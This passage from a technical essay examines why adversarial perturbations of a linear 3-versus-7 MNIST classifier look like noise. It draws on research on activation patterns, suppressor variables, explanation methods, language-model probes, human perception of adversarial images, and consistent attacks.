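wᵢ = (1.9025dᵢ − 0.95(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ₊₁)) / 0.0975

In the middle of a broad stroke, dᵢ is about the same as at the neighbouring pixels, so these values almost cancel and the weight is 0.026 times dᵢ. If a pixel differs between the classes and its neighbours do not, its weight is 19.5 times dᵢ, a factor about 760 times as large, and the neighbours get large weights of the opposite sign. The weights therefore show small irregularities in the class averages much more strongly than the strokes people would recognise.

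The weights look like speckle even though the formula uses the exact averages and the exact covariance, so the effect doesn't depend on a limited sample. With a real training set, the same division also magnifies chance errors in the estimated averages, which produces tilting through overfitting.

The formula applies only approximately to the real digits. Pixel values in MNIST are mostly near 0 or 1 and don't follow a normal distribution, and 3s and 7s vary in different ways. Pixels that are blank in every image have no variance, so the covariance matrix has no inverse, and anyone who uses the formula has to modify the matrix first.

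The usual addition is an L2 penalty of strength k. In ridge regression, which is least squares with this penalty, the weight along each direction is the difference between the averages divided by the sum of the variance and k. Directions with a variance far below k lose most of their magnification. As k grows, the weights approach the difference between the averages, as Tanay and Griffin found with their most strongly regularised classifier.

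Haufe and colleagues nevertheless warned that regularisation doesn't make weights safe to read as a picture. In the two-pixel example, the penalised weights are proportional to (100 + k, −100). With k = 10 they are about (1, −0.9), but accuracy falls from 100% to 86%. With k = 100 the weight on pixel 2 is half the size of the weight on pixel 1, and accuracy is 58%. If an L1 penalty, which tends to set weights to exactly zero, removes pixel 2, accuracy falls to 54%.

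### Activation patterns in simulations and brain recordings

The step from filter to pattern works for any linear model, however it was trained. We can write each input as a multiple of the model's output plus a remainder uncorrelated with the output. Haufe and colleagues proved that the only multiples satisfying this condition are the entries of Σw divided by the variance of the output.

The researchers tested the method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from an 8 by 8 grid of sensors. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a strong distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper left and upper right. The mixture was 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% other noise. The correlation between the weights of logistic regressions and the true location of the signal was 0.44 without regularisation, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an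 L2 penalty. For the activation patterns of the same models, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99.

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that a significance test would have found them significant. Getting the same weights in repeated experiments therefore doesn't show that they mark class information.

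The team found the same contrast in real data when they extracted five rhythms from the electrical activity on a resting person's scalp. The filters varied sharply from one electrode to the next, while the patterns were smooth. A single electrical source in the brain could account for each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, but the best match for the filters was only 0.27 to 0.56. The filters came from a method for separating rhythms, not a classifier, so speckled weights are a more general result of extracting a weak signal from correlated measurements.

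Neuroscientists have since adopted the transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings because the raw weights can be nonzero for sources with no relevant signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses it to find which brain areas contribute to decoding speech.

For digits, the transformation may be less informative than it seems. Haufe and colleagues showed that when the classifier comes from ordinary least squares, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the label. With two classes, this means the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages, which anyone can compute from the labeled images without training a classifier. A clean picture of a 3 and a 7 obtained this way would confirm that the classifier's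 output tracks the digits, but it would not show how the classifier produces that output.

### Suppressor variables and explanation methods

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, trace the idea of a suppressor to work from 1941 and note that later definitions partly contradict one another. In their medical example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring the blood glucose of a patient who has eaten breakfast. Glucose rises by 40 units with diabetes and by 0.4 units for each unit of carbohydrate in the meal. Breakfast has no bearing on whether the patient has diabetes, but a good model subtracts its effect on glucose. A standard importance score then suggests that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely.

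That score was a Shapley value, which measures how much learning an input changes the prediction, averaged over all the combinations of other inputs that might already be known. Many other methods for explaining a model's predictions also give each input an importance score. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that such a score is fit for most of its advertised uses only if every input it marks as important is statistically associated with the target. They list eleven popular methods that can fail this requirement.

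Their paper also explains why interpreting weights requires the data. In the example above, the weights (1, −1) cancel noise. Suppose instead that the two pixels have independent noise, and that the first class is brighter on pixel 1 and darker on pixel 2. The best weights are again (1, −1), but each pixel is now evidence of the class, and the activation pattern is also (1, −1). The third and fourth explanations can therefore produce the same weight vector and the same attack, and only the covariance of the inputs shows which one applies.

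Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores exactly for a two-input problem. One input contains the signal plus noise with standard deviation s₁, the other contains only noise with standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between the two noises is c. The best weights are proportional to

(1, −c s₁/s₂)

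The suppressor gets a weight of zero only if the noises are uncorrelated. The model's gradient, permutation importance (which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy), LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one example) and the usual forms of SHAP (which approximate Shapley values) all gave the suppressor some importance. The activation pattern and a few other methods that use the correlations in the data gave it none.

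This formula also shows how much the perfect example depends on the noises being perfectly correlated. If both noises have a standard deviation of 10 and c is 0.9, the weights are (1, −0.9), almost the same as before, but the classifier is right only 59% of the time, so a large weight on a suppressor doesn't mean the suppressor helps much.

In an earlier experiment, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the methods on images whose informative pixels were known. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 8-by-8-pixel images, with a signal and a distractor in the same corners as in the brain simulation. They trained logistic regressions and measured how often each explanation method ranked a pixel with class information above one without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. At the strongest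 signal, where classification was nearly perfect, activation patterns and three related methods scored close to 1, while LIME and permutation importance stayed near 0.6. Some methods assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal.

The scoring favours activation patterns because it counts a pixel as important exactly when the pixel is associated with the label, and activation patterns estimate that association. A method that reported the classifier's weights perfectly would not get a full score. The experiment shows that many methods fail to locate class information, but not that they misdescribe the classifier. The researchers also cautioned that the size of the problem probably varies greatly between applications.

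Removing the correlations before training is an obvious remedy. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five ways of doing so with 16 explanation methods. They trained logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network on images of small block shapes against a noisy background. Explanations were less precise when the background noise was correlated between pixels. The three best transformations nearly restored the average precision, but the improvement varied between explanation methods.

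The two-pixel example suggests why this can fail. Sphering, one of the three best transformations in that study, replaces each pixel with a mixture of both, chosen so that the new pixels are uncorrelated and as close as possible to the old ones. The best weights on the new pixels are about 0.74 and −0.67, so the second still gets nearly as much weight as the first, because the mixing put some of the signal into it. The attack on the original pixels doesn't change. Whitening can make an explanation look better while leaving the classifier just as fragile, or more so, as Tanay and Griffin found when they whitened the digits.

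*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends activation patterns to nonlinear models. Its method approximates a network near one image with a linear model, then computes how the inputs of similar images vary with that model's output. On 64 by 64 images of block shapes, the method usually located the shapes better than the other explanation methods. But when the shapes could appear anywhere on a correlated background, simple edge detectors did as well or better. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a method explains a network's decisions. The edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, which had no clear edges.

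Explanations also go wrong for reasons other than suppressors. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that conspicuous image features receive high importance scores whether or not they are informative.

Martin and Haufe raise a different objection, which is that judging each input by its own association with the target can miss inputs that are informative only in combination. If the label is whether two coin tosses match, neither toss predicts it alone, but together they determine it. This matters for neural networks but hardly for a logistic regression on raw pixels, which can't represent such a rule. A linear classifier can use an individually uninformative pixel only to adjust for what other pixels contribute.

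### What the weights get right

An activation pattern describes the data, but an attacker wants to know about the classifier. In the two-pixel example, raising pixel 2 by slightly more than 1 flips the answer for every image of the first class. This can be calculated exactly from the weights, while the pattern (1, 0) might suggest that changing pixel 2 is harmless.

Attacking along the pattern works, but it requires a larger change. Moving pixel 1 alone takes a change of 1, twice the per-pixel change in the best attack. For any linear classifier, the L2 distance to the decision boundary along the difference between the class averages is 1/cos δ times the shortest distance, where δ is the deviation angle. This factor is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 8.2 at 83 degrees, the angle of Tanay and Griffin's most overfitted classifier.

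Some of the criticism of explanation methods doesn't apply to adversarial examples. In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues showed that the smallest change that reverses the best classifier's decision always alters the suppressor too, and warned that people might wrongly infer a link between the suppressor and the class. But under an L2 limit, that smallest change is the adversarial perturbation, so it shows exactly what the classifier responds to, even though it is a poor guide to what distinguishes the classes.

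The disagreement is about which changes to consider. Haufe and colleagues say of a similar example that changing the suppressor wouldn't affect the model's output. That is true if the noise changes, because both inputs then change together and the classifier subtracts one from the other. But an attacker edits the image after the noise is in it, and can change pixel 2 without changing pixel 1. The attack succeeds by breaking the correlation that the classifier relies on to cancel the noise. In their image experiment, Wilming and colleagues criticised explanation methods for treating correlated inputs as if they could change independently, but an attacker can change them independently. They accepted that measuring an input's influence on the output can help people debug a model.

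### Probes inside language models

The same choice between weights and averages arises when researchers study language models. A linear probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on a model's activations. These are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. A probe might learn to tell true statements from false ones, and researchers would then want to know whether its weight vector is the direction in which the model represents truth.

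In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with a mass-mean probe, whose weight vector is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. This vector points in the nearest centroid direction. The two probes generalised about equally well to new sets of statements, but shifting the activations along the mass-mean direction had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true than shifting them along the logistic regression direction.

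Marks and Tegmark explained this as noise cancelling. If the model represents another feature in a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression turns its weights away from the truth direction to ignore that feature. To classify statements similar to those in the training set, they multiplied the difference between the averages by the inverse covariance, which gives the formula derived above.

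Wu, Arora and colleagues found a similar split in *AxBench* (2025), which compares ways to detect and control concepts in language models. Differences between averages detected concepts about as well as trained linear probes did, but were better at steering what the model wrote. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than either method.

These results don't contradict the point that weights show how a classifier reacts. A probe's weights show how the probe reacts, but the language model's later layers apply their own weights to the same activations, and those weights don't necessarily cancel the same noise. The difference between the averages has a weakness too, since it includes anything else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as their topic or length. The smallest L2 change to the activations that fools the probe itself is still along the probe's weights.

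## Can people recognise the pattern?

Researchers disagree about whether the perturbation looks meaningless, although the four explanations mostly assume it does. Goodfellow and colleagues reported only their own impression. Tanay and Griffin, as well as Galloway and colleagues, thought they could interpret the same published figure.

### A 3 minus a 7

Tanay and Griffin compared the weights of the original logistic regression with a picture of the average 3 minus the average 7, and with the weights of their own support vector machines, one for the small digits and one for the enlarged ones. They thought all the pictures looked alike. They also noted that broad areas of light and dark dominate the logistic regression's weights, whereas the perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was a fine speckle that they couldn't interpret either.

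However, Goodfellow and colleagues were describing a picture of the signs of the weights, while Tanay and Griffin were describing a picture of the weights themselves, which give the worst perturbation under the L2 norm they used. Both could be right if people can make out the digits in the weights but not in the signs.

Galloway and colleagues argued that the signs partly obscure a pattern that the weights show more clearly. To support this, they trained a binarised model, a logistic regression whose weights can take only two values. Its weights looked almost identical to the original picture of the signs. A binarised model can't ignore the blank border of the image by setting those weights to zero, so the best it can do is give each value to about half of the border pixels, which makes their effects roughly cancel. Galloway and colleagues suggested cropping the images or allowing zero as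 a third value.

The comparison explains the noisy border well, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern has a clear meaning. The two pictures are nearly identical, so a viewer who can't recognise the pattern in one can't recognise it in the other.

### What the signs leave out

Some made-up weights show how much information disappears:

| Pixel | Weight | Sign | Shift in the score at ε = 0.25 |
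|---|---|---|---|
| In a stroke that only 3s have | 0.60 | +1 | 0.15 |
| In a stroke that only 7s have | −0.50 | −1 | 0.125 |
| In the top stroke, which both digits have | 0.03 | +1 | 0.0075 |
| In the border | 0.001 | +1 | 0.00025 |
| Next to it in the border | −0.001 | −1 | 0.00025 |

The two border pixels would look the same mid-grey in a picture of the weights, but in a picture of the signs one is white and the other black, the same contrast as between the two most decisive pixels.

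The border is four pixels wide and also contains 384 of the picture's 784 pixels, so 49% of what a viewer sees could have almost no effect on the classifier. If every border pixel had a weight of 0.001 or −0.001, changing all of them would shift the score by 0.096, less than changing the single pixel with a weight of 0.60.

The border can look random because a pixel that is blank in every training image keeps its random starting weight. An L2 penalty shrinks that weight but doesn't change its sign. Galloway and colleagues note that standard software returns zero for the sign of zero, so weights of exactly zero would have left the border plain grey.

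Where the signs alternate from pixel to pixel in the middle of the picture, the weights themselves must alternate, as they do when a classifier overfits or cancels noise. Taking the signs alone doesn't explain this speckle. The average digits are blurry, and neighbouring pixels mostly differ between the classes in the same direction, so the signs of the average 3 minus the average 7 would form solid patches, in which a viewer might make out parts of the digits.

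Galloway and colleagues also tried an attack that keeps some information about the size of the weights. They scaled the weights up and clipped them at ε, so pixels with very small weights changed less than the others. This fooled their model almost as often as the sign pattern did, and reduced the average L2 distortion from 4.57% to 4.00%. They could clearly see an average 3 in the altered 7s and an average 7 in the altered 3s, and thought that even people would find the altered images ambiguous.

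But they did this with a different classifier. They set its starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and then trained it with an L2 penalty, so it is not surprising that the digits were still visible. They did report that training from scratch with such a penalty leads to roughly the same weights. In the weights of the original logistic regression, they said the faint dark pixels resembled a slightly rotated question mark, even though they knew the model was trained to tell 3s from 7s.

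### Resemblance and recognition

Tanay and Griffin show readers the average 3, the average 7 and the difference between them before showing the weights, so readers already know which shapes to look for. Noticing a resemblance this way is much easier than recognising that an unlabelled pattern has to do with 3s and 7s, which is closer to what Goodfellow and colleagues said people couldn't do.

Neither group reported showing the pictures to anyone else. An easy test would be to train a classifier on each of the 45 pairs of digits, show people the signs of its weights, and ask which two digits it separates. Guessing would be right 2.2% of the time. Repeating the test with the full weights, and again with the border removed, would show how much of the difficulty comes from taking the signs.

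### Guessing what a network saw

Psychologists have run similar tests with images that fool deep networks. None of the experiments described here used a pattern from a linear classifier, so they provide only indirect evidence about the 3s and 7s.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine sometimes labelled pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its labels. In one experiment, 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that a deep network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. They chose the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time, and 98% of the participants did better than chance.

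The experiment closest to the 3s and 7s used 100 handwritten digits altered to make a network misread them. Another 200 people had to say which other digit the network had classified each one as. Of the 164 people left after exclusions, 89% did better than chance. But the alterations were quite different from Goodfellow and colleagues' pattern, which changes every pixel by the same small amount. They changed up to 14% of the pixels, often in important parts of the digit. Zhou and Firestone expected people to fail when every pixel changes slightly. For example, they doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a photograph of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon.

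Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that the share of people who beat chance says little about how often people agree with the network. When participants had 48 labels to choose from, Zhou and Firestone counted anyone who matched the network on two of the 48 images as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it once. By that count, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement:

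| Task | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static, eight to choose from | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered area | 73% | 50% |
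| Altered 3D objects | 60% | 50% |

Participants would score 16% on the digits if they knew the answer about one time in 18 and guessed the rest of the time. Zhou and Firestone had good evidence that people can pick up something from these images, but people picked up very little from the digits.

How often people choose the network's label also depends on the alternatives. In a new experiment with 200 people, Dujmović and colleagues used ten of the abstract patterns and offered four labels for each. With random alternatives, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. This fell to 28.5% when the alternatives shared visible features with the pattern. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network classified as a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. The advantage over guessing, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's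 d), fell from 1.54 to 0.30.

They also tested patterns that a digit network confidently classifies as particular digits. With ten digits to choose from, 198 people did no better than chance on the patterns that looked like static, and only slightly better on more regular ones (d = 0.44).

A test of the 3-versus-7 pattern would have the same problem. Someone choosing between "3 and 7" and "0 and 1" might succeed by noticing a single curve, but fail if the alternative were "3 and 9". Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could easily identify the label a network had given an image without some idea of the possible labels. They compared the images to a cloud that resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be a real one.

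### Influence without recognition

A pattern that nobody can name might still affect what people see. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), using photographs altered to fool groups of deep networks. The team included Goodfellow and Shlens, who co-wrote the 2014 paper.

In the first experiment, 38 people saw each photograph briefly and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed each colour value by up to 32 levels out of 256. People's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than when the same alteration was upside down (d = 0.66). However, a brief glimpse makes mistakes more likely, and an alteration this large might have hidden parts of the animal.

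Three further experiments, with about 390 people each, avoided these problems. Participants looked at two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked, then chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, they might be asked which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. One had been altered to push networks towards "cat" and the other towards a different wrong class. With changes of at most two levels, people chose the version altered towards the given class 52% of the time (d = 0.18), while a network not used to make the images selected it 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more, and over all sizes from 2 to 16 levels, the bias in this experiment was between 5 and 7 percentage points.

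These results show that people can be wrong when they judge a perturbation to be irrelevant noise, but not that they recognised anything in it. When asked directly what was in a single altered photograph, participants made relatively few errors, even at 16 levels.

The perturbation of the 3s and 7s is much larger, at about 64 levels, but it may be less effective for its size. In another experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared alterations from two types of network. People strongly preferred the alterations from one type, which followed edges in the photograph more closely (d = 0.91). The worst perturbation for a linear classifier is the same for every 3, so it can't follow the strokes of any particular digit.

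### Estimating what a person looks for

Vision scientists have a more direct way to compare people with a linear classifier. They show someone many images with random noise added, record each answer, and average the noise separately for each answer. The difference between the averages is called a classification image. It estimates the person's template, which is the weight each pixel has in their decision.

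Ahumada (2001), in *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, proved that this works for an observer who decides as a linear classifier does, by comparing a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. Suppose the noise is white, meaning that it is independent and equally strong in every pixel, and follows a normal distribution. The answer then depends on the noise only through its component along the weight vector. The components in all other directions have no effect on the answer, so they average out to zero. What remains is

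average noise for a given answer = v × w

where w is the weight vector and v is a number that depends on how often the observer gives that answer. People don't always give the same answer to the same image, which Ahumada modelled as a threshold that varies at random. This makes v smaller but doesn't change the direction of w.

In the first visual example, Ahumada was the observer for 1,600 trials, judging whether the right half of a line was level with the left half or one pixel higher. Only the right half ever moved, so the ideal template would give the left half no weight. The classification image had weights on both sides, presumably because Ahumada was unsure of the line's exact position and had to compare the two halves. The error rate alone would not have shown that he was using both.

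A researcher could use the same method to estimate a person's weights for 3s and 7s, then measure the angle between them and a classifier's weights. With 784 pixels, this would take many trials. The estimate's correlation with the person's true weights would be at best about 0.75 after 1,600 trials and about 0.94 after 10,000. The result would only approximate how people read digits, because they also recognise a 3 when it is shifted or slanted, which no single template can do.

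The choice of images matters too. For two fixed images in white noise, Ahumada showed that the ideal weights are one image minus the other. If the images were the average 3 and the average 7, these would be the weights of the nearest centroid classifier. Ahumada measures an observer's efficiency by the squared correlation between the actual and ideal weights, which here equals cos²δ, where δ is the deviation angle. Tanay and Griffin's most overfitted classifier would have an efficiency of 1.6%, although it classifies real handwritten digits well. Cancelling noise that several pixels share helps with real handwriting but not with white noise, which is independent in each pixel. A fairer comparison would add the noise to many different handwritten digits.

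The added noise still has to be white. If it is correlated between pixels, the average is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. The same calculation gives the activation pattern, and the result can look smooth even when the weights do not.

*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) applied the method to machines. Borji and Lin gave a million images of white noise to classifiers trained on all ten digits and averaged the images that each classifier assigned to each digit. For a convolutional network, they found it very easy to tell which digit most of the averages represented. For a logistic regression, they thought the averages did not resemble digits. This was again the researchers' own impression, but it agrees with that of Goodfellow and colleagues.

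They then used the averages as templates, assigning each test digit to the template that matched it best. The network's recognisable templates classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, while the logistic regression's unrecognisable ones classified 47.6%. The average training images, which look like blurry digits, reached 63.1%, and the logistic regression's actual weights reached 83.8%. The network was 99.2% accurate, so its templates captured little of how it worked. The templates that are easiest for people to read are therefore not the most accurate for linear classification.

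## How much of the perturbation is a real change of class?

Adding the perturbation to a 3 may make the image slightly more like a 7, even if no one can see a 7 in the pattern. To that extent, the classifier's score should change. The rest of the perturbation changes nothing that distinguishes the two digits, and affects the score only because the classifier is wrong about where they differ. If that part is large, the pattern may look meaningless because it mostly reflects the classifier's errors.

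### Consistent and inconsistent attacks

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro separate the two parts by comparing the trained model with a true classifier, which determines the labels. They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's answer without changing the true classifier's score at all, and inconsistent if it changes that score. By this strict standard, an attack that makes a 3 even slightly more like a 7 is inconsistent, even if everyone still reads it as a 3.

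They define three error rates. The robust error is the share of images the model gets wrong when the attacker may use any perturbation up to a given size. The consistent robust error allows the attacker only consistent perturbations. The consistent boundary error also leaves out images the model got wrong before the attack, so it counts only the errors that consistent attacks cause. The error rate under attacks that preserve the true label lies between the consistent robust error and the robust error.

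The original 3-versus-7 classifier's 99% error rate under attack is its robust error. Calculating its two consistent errors requires knowing the true classifier.

### When a consistent attack exists

Suppose the true classifier is also linear, with weight vector t, and the model has weights w and gives an image the score z. A consistent attack η must satisfy t·η = 0, so w·η equals (w − μt)·η for any number μ. The most that the attacker can shift the score therefore depends on the smallest of the vectors w − μt. Vilucchio and colleagues proved that a consistent attack of size ε exists when

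ε × min ‖w − μt‖∗ ≥ |z|

where the minimum is over all μ, and ‖·‖∗ is the L1 norm for an L∞ attack and the L2 norm for an L2 attack. An unrestricted attack needs only ε‖w‖∗ ≥ |z|.

In the L2 case, the minimum is the length of the part of w perpendicular to t, which is ‖w‖ sin θ, where θ is the angle between w and t. The smallest consistent attack is therefore 1/sin θ times as large as the smallest unrestricted one. If cos θ = 0.9, then sin θ = √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.44, and the consistent attack must be about 2.3 times as large.

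In a two-pixel example with t = (1, 0) and w = (0.9, 0.44), the image (1, 0.23) is at a distance of 1 from both the true boundary and the model's. The smallest unrestricted attack subtracts (0.9, 0.44), which moves the image to (0.1, −0.21). The image is now on the model's boundary and only 0.1 from the true one, so it has almost changed class, and a change in the model's label is hardly a mistake. The smallest consistent attack subtracts 2.3 from the second pixel alone, which leaves the image at a distance of 1 from the true boundary.

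The unrestricted attack lowers the model's score by 1. Its change to the first pixel accounts for 0.81 of this and its change to the second for 0.19. For any L2 attack along w, the share of the shift that comes from a real movement towards the other class is cos²θ:

| Cosine between model and true weights | Share of the score shift that is real | Size of the smallest consistent attack, relative to the smallest unrestricted one |
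|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 7.1 |

A fairly accurate weight vector can still look rather noisy. At a cosine of 0.9, the model's error causes only 19% of the shift, but the error's part of the pattern is almost half as strong as the part that shows the real difference (0.44 against 0.9).

### Results for Gaussian inputs

The condition above holds for any images, but Vilucchio and colleagues assume that inputs are normally distributed to work out how often attacks succeed. If the true classifier also makes no random errors, the consistent robust error at size ε equals the ordinary robust error at size ρε, where ρ is the ratio of min ‖w − μt‖∗ to ‖w‖∗. They also prove that the consistent robust error is at least ρ times the robust error. With ρ = 0.44 and a robust error of 99%, the consistent robust error would be at least 43%.

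In this model, consistent attacks exist for more inputs as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the inputs vary equally in every direction and have a typical length of 1, the cosine is 0.9, and the attacker can make an L2 change of 0.1. A consistent attack exists for 11% of inputs in 10 dimensions, 78% in 784 dimensions and practically all of them in 10,000. An input's distance from any one boundary shrinks as its length spreads over more dimensions. Enlarging digits by copying pixels doesn't have this effect, so the result doesn't contradict Tanay and Griffin's experiment.

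The researchers also calculated that when the number of training examples equalled the number of dimensions, d, a consistent L2 attack of about 1/√d was enough to reverse half the model's answers. For 784 dimensions, that is 3.6% of the length of a typical input. With more training examples, all three errors fell, and the consistent robust error fell faster than the robust error.

Regularisation can help if it uses the norm that measures the attacker's effect, such as an L1 penalty against an L∞ attack. That norm of the weight vector w is an upper bound on min ‖w − μt‖∗. But any penalty helps only if it changes the direction of w.

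Results on overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable weights than the task needs, are mixed. Vilucchio and colleagues studied a setting in which the true classifier uses d hidden variables, the learner sees p noisy features, and the attacker alters the hidden variables. As p rose relative to the number of training examples, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about the same or rose slightly, but the consistent robust error fell. A small neural network behaved similarly, and its consistent robust error fell because its accuracy on unaltered inputs improved. The theory predicts that both consistent errors reverse direction when p is extremely large. The digit classifier is far from that regime, since it has about 16 training images for each weight.

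### Which classifier is the true one?

These exact formulas require Gaussian inputs and a known true classifier. Images of real digits aren't Gaussian, and their true classifier is unknown. When Vilucchio and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten 0s and 1s, they first trained a linear classifier on transformed images and used its answers as the true labels. The results followed the theory's general trends, but they don't show how much of an attack on a digit is a real change in the digit.

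The answer also depends on which classifier we treat as the true one. In the two-pixel example of noise cancelling, the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). If that is the true classifier, a model with the same weights has no consistent adversarial examples, because every attack that changes its score changes the true score equally. But if the true classifier is a person who looks only at pixel 1, where the signal is, the true weights are (1, 0). Changing pixel 2 alone is then a consistent attack, and it needs a per-pixel change of 1, compared with 0.5 for the unrestricted attack.

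Fragile evidence raises the same difficulty. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, reversing the weak inputs changes the odds that the best classifier would give, even if a person would barely notice. The attack is therefore a real movement towards the other class by the best classifier's standard, though by human judgement almost none of it may be a change of class. For this reason, I don't expect a single percentage for the 3s and 7s. We can still ask, without settling on a true classifier, how much of the weight vector is chance error that more data would remove.

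### Errors from having too few examples

Vilucchio and colleagues point out that a better training method can remove only part of a model's error. With limited examples, even the best method usually leaves some angle between the model's weights and the true ones. That angle may barely affect accuracy yet still make the model easy to attack.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, measured this gap in a simple model. The two classes are round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred on t and −t, where t has length √d. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A linear classifier can use a single training example as its weight vector, reversing the sign if the example comes from the second class. With high probability, this classifier mislabels at most 1% of new examples.

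Robust classification takes more. Averaging n examples in the same way keeps the error under an L∞ attack below 1% if n is at least a constant times

ε²√d

for ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller attacks, one example is still enough. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that this is close to the best anyone can do. If the noise is at the upper end of the range and n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning method has an expected robust error of about one half, whatever kind of classifier it produces.

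The proof uses an attacker who has seen the same training examples as the learner. The attacker works out the best estimate of t from these examples, subtracts it from examples of the first class and adds it to examples of the second. As far as anyone can tell from the training data, the two classes now have the same distribution. When there are few training examples, the estimate is close to zero in every input, so the attack stays within its limit. The same perturbation defeats every learner, and it hardly moves the examples towards the true centre of the other class.

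Some made-up numbers show what happens to the weights. Let d be 10,000, let every entry of t be 1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 5:

| Training examples | Cosine with true weights | Weights with the correct sign | Errors at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% | about half |
| 10 | 0.53 | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.89 | 98% | under 0.1% |

Without an attack, the error rate is below 0.1% in every row, even for the classifier trained on one example. Yet the signs of that classifier's weights are right only slightly more often than chance, so its adversarial perturbation would look like static even if t were a perfect drawing of a 3 minus a 7.

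The original digit classifier had far more data than this. The square root of 784 is 28, and there are 12,396 training images of 3s and 7s, so the Gaussian model's data shortage seems unlikely here. But the noise in that model is equally strong in every direction, and the learner only has to estimate the class averages. A digit classifier also has to learn how pixels vary together, which is harder.

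Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, gives the standard large-sample formula for the chance error in logistic regression weights. Without regularisation, their covariance is

(XᵀPX)⁻¹

where X contains the training images, one per row, and P is a diagonal matrix containing p(1 − p) for each image, with p the model's probability that the image is a 3. Doubling the number of similar images halves the variance of the weights. But if the images vary a tenth as much along one direction as along another, the chance error in the weight along it is about ten times as large. Images that the model classifies confidently also add little information. One with a probability of 99% counts for about a twenty-fifth as much as one at 50%, so 12,396 mostly easy digits may determine the weights less precisely than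 their number suggests.

An L2 penalty reduces this chance error but also biases the weights towards zero. The formula is only a rough guide for raw digits, because their blank border pixels again leave the matrix without an inverse.

Schmidt and colleagues found another way to overcome the shortage of examples when images are nearly black and white. In their second model, every input is −1 or 1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. Rounding each input to −1 or 1 before classifying it undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is then enough. Adding a similar step to neural networks greatly reduced the number of MNIST digits they needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on colour photographs. Rounding at 0.5 should also undo most of the attack on the 3s and 7s at ε = 0.25 without changing the weights.

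### Do different training sets give the same weights?

If chance produced the odd-looking part of the weights, classifiers trained on different samples of digits should differ in that part. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear classifier learns about the same weights from different subsets of the training data, because learning algorithms generalise. This would explain why one adversarial example fools many models. Their evidence for stable weights was only indirect, as they checked how often different kinds of model gave the same wrong answer.

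Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, came closer to a direct test. They divided MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained a ten-digit softmax regression on each. They then altered 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.3 to fool one of the models. Each of the other models misclassified more than 94% of these images.

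Unrelated weights could not produce this result, but partly noisy weights could. If two weight vectors have a cosine of 0.5, an L2 attack along one shifts the other's score half as far, after adjusting for the lengths of the vectors. An attack twice as large as needed to fool the first model would therefore fool both. Papernot and colleagues chose an ε large enough for nearly every altered image to fool its intended model, so the attack was larger than necessary for most images.

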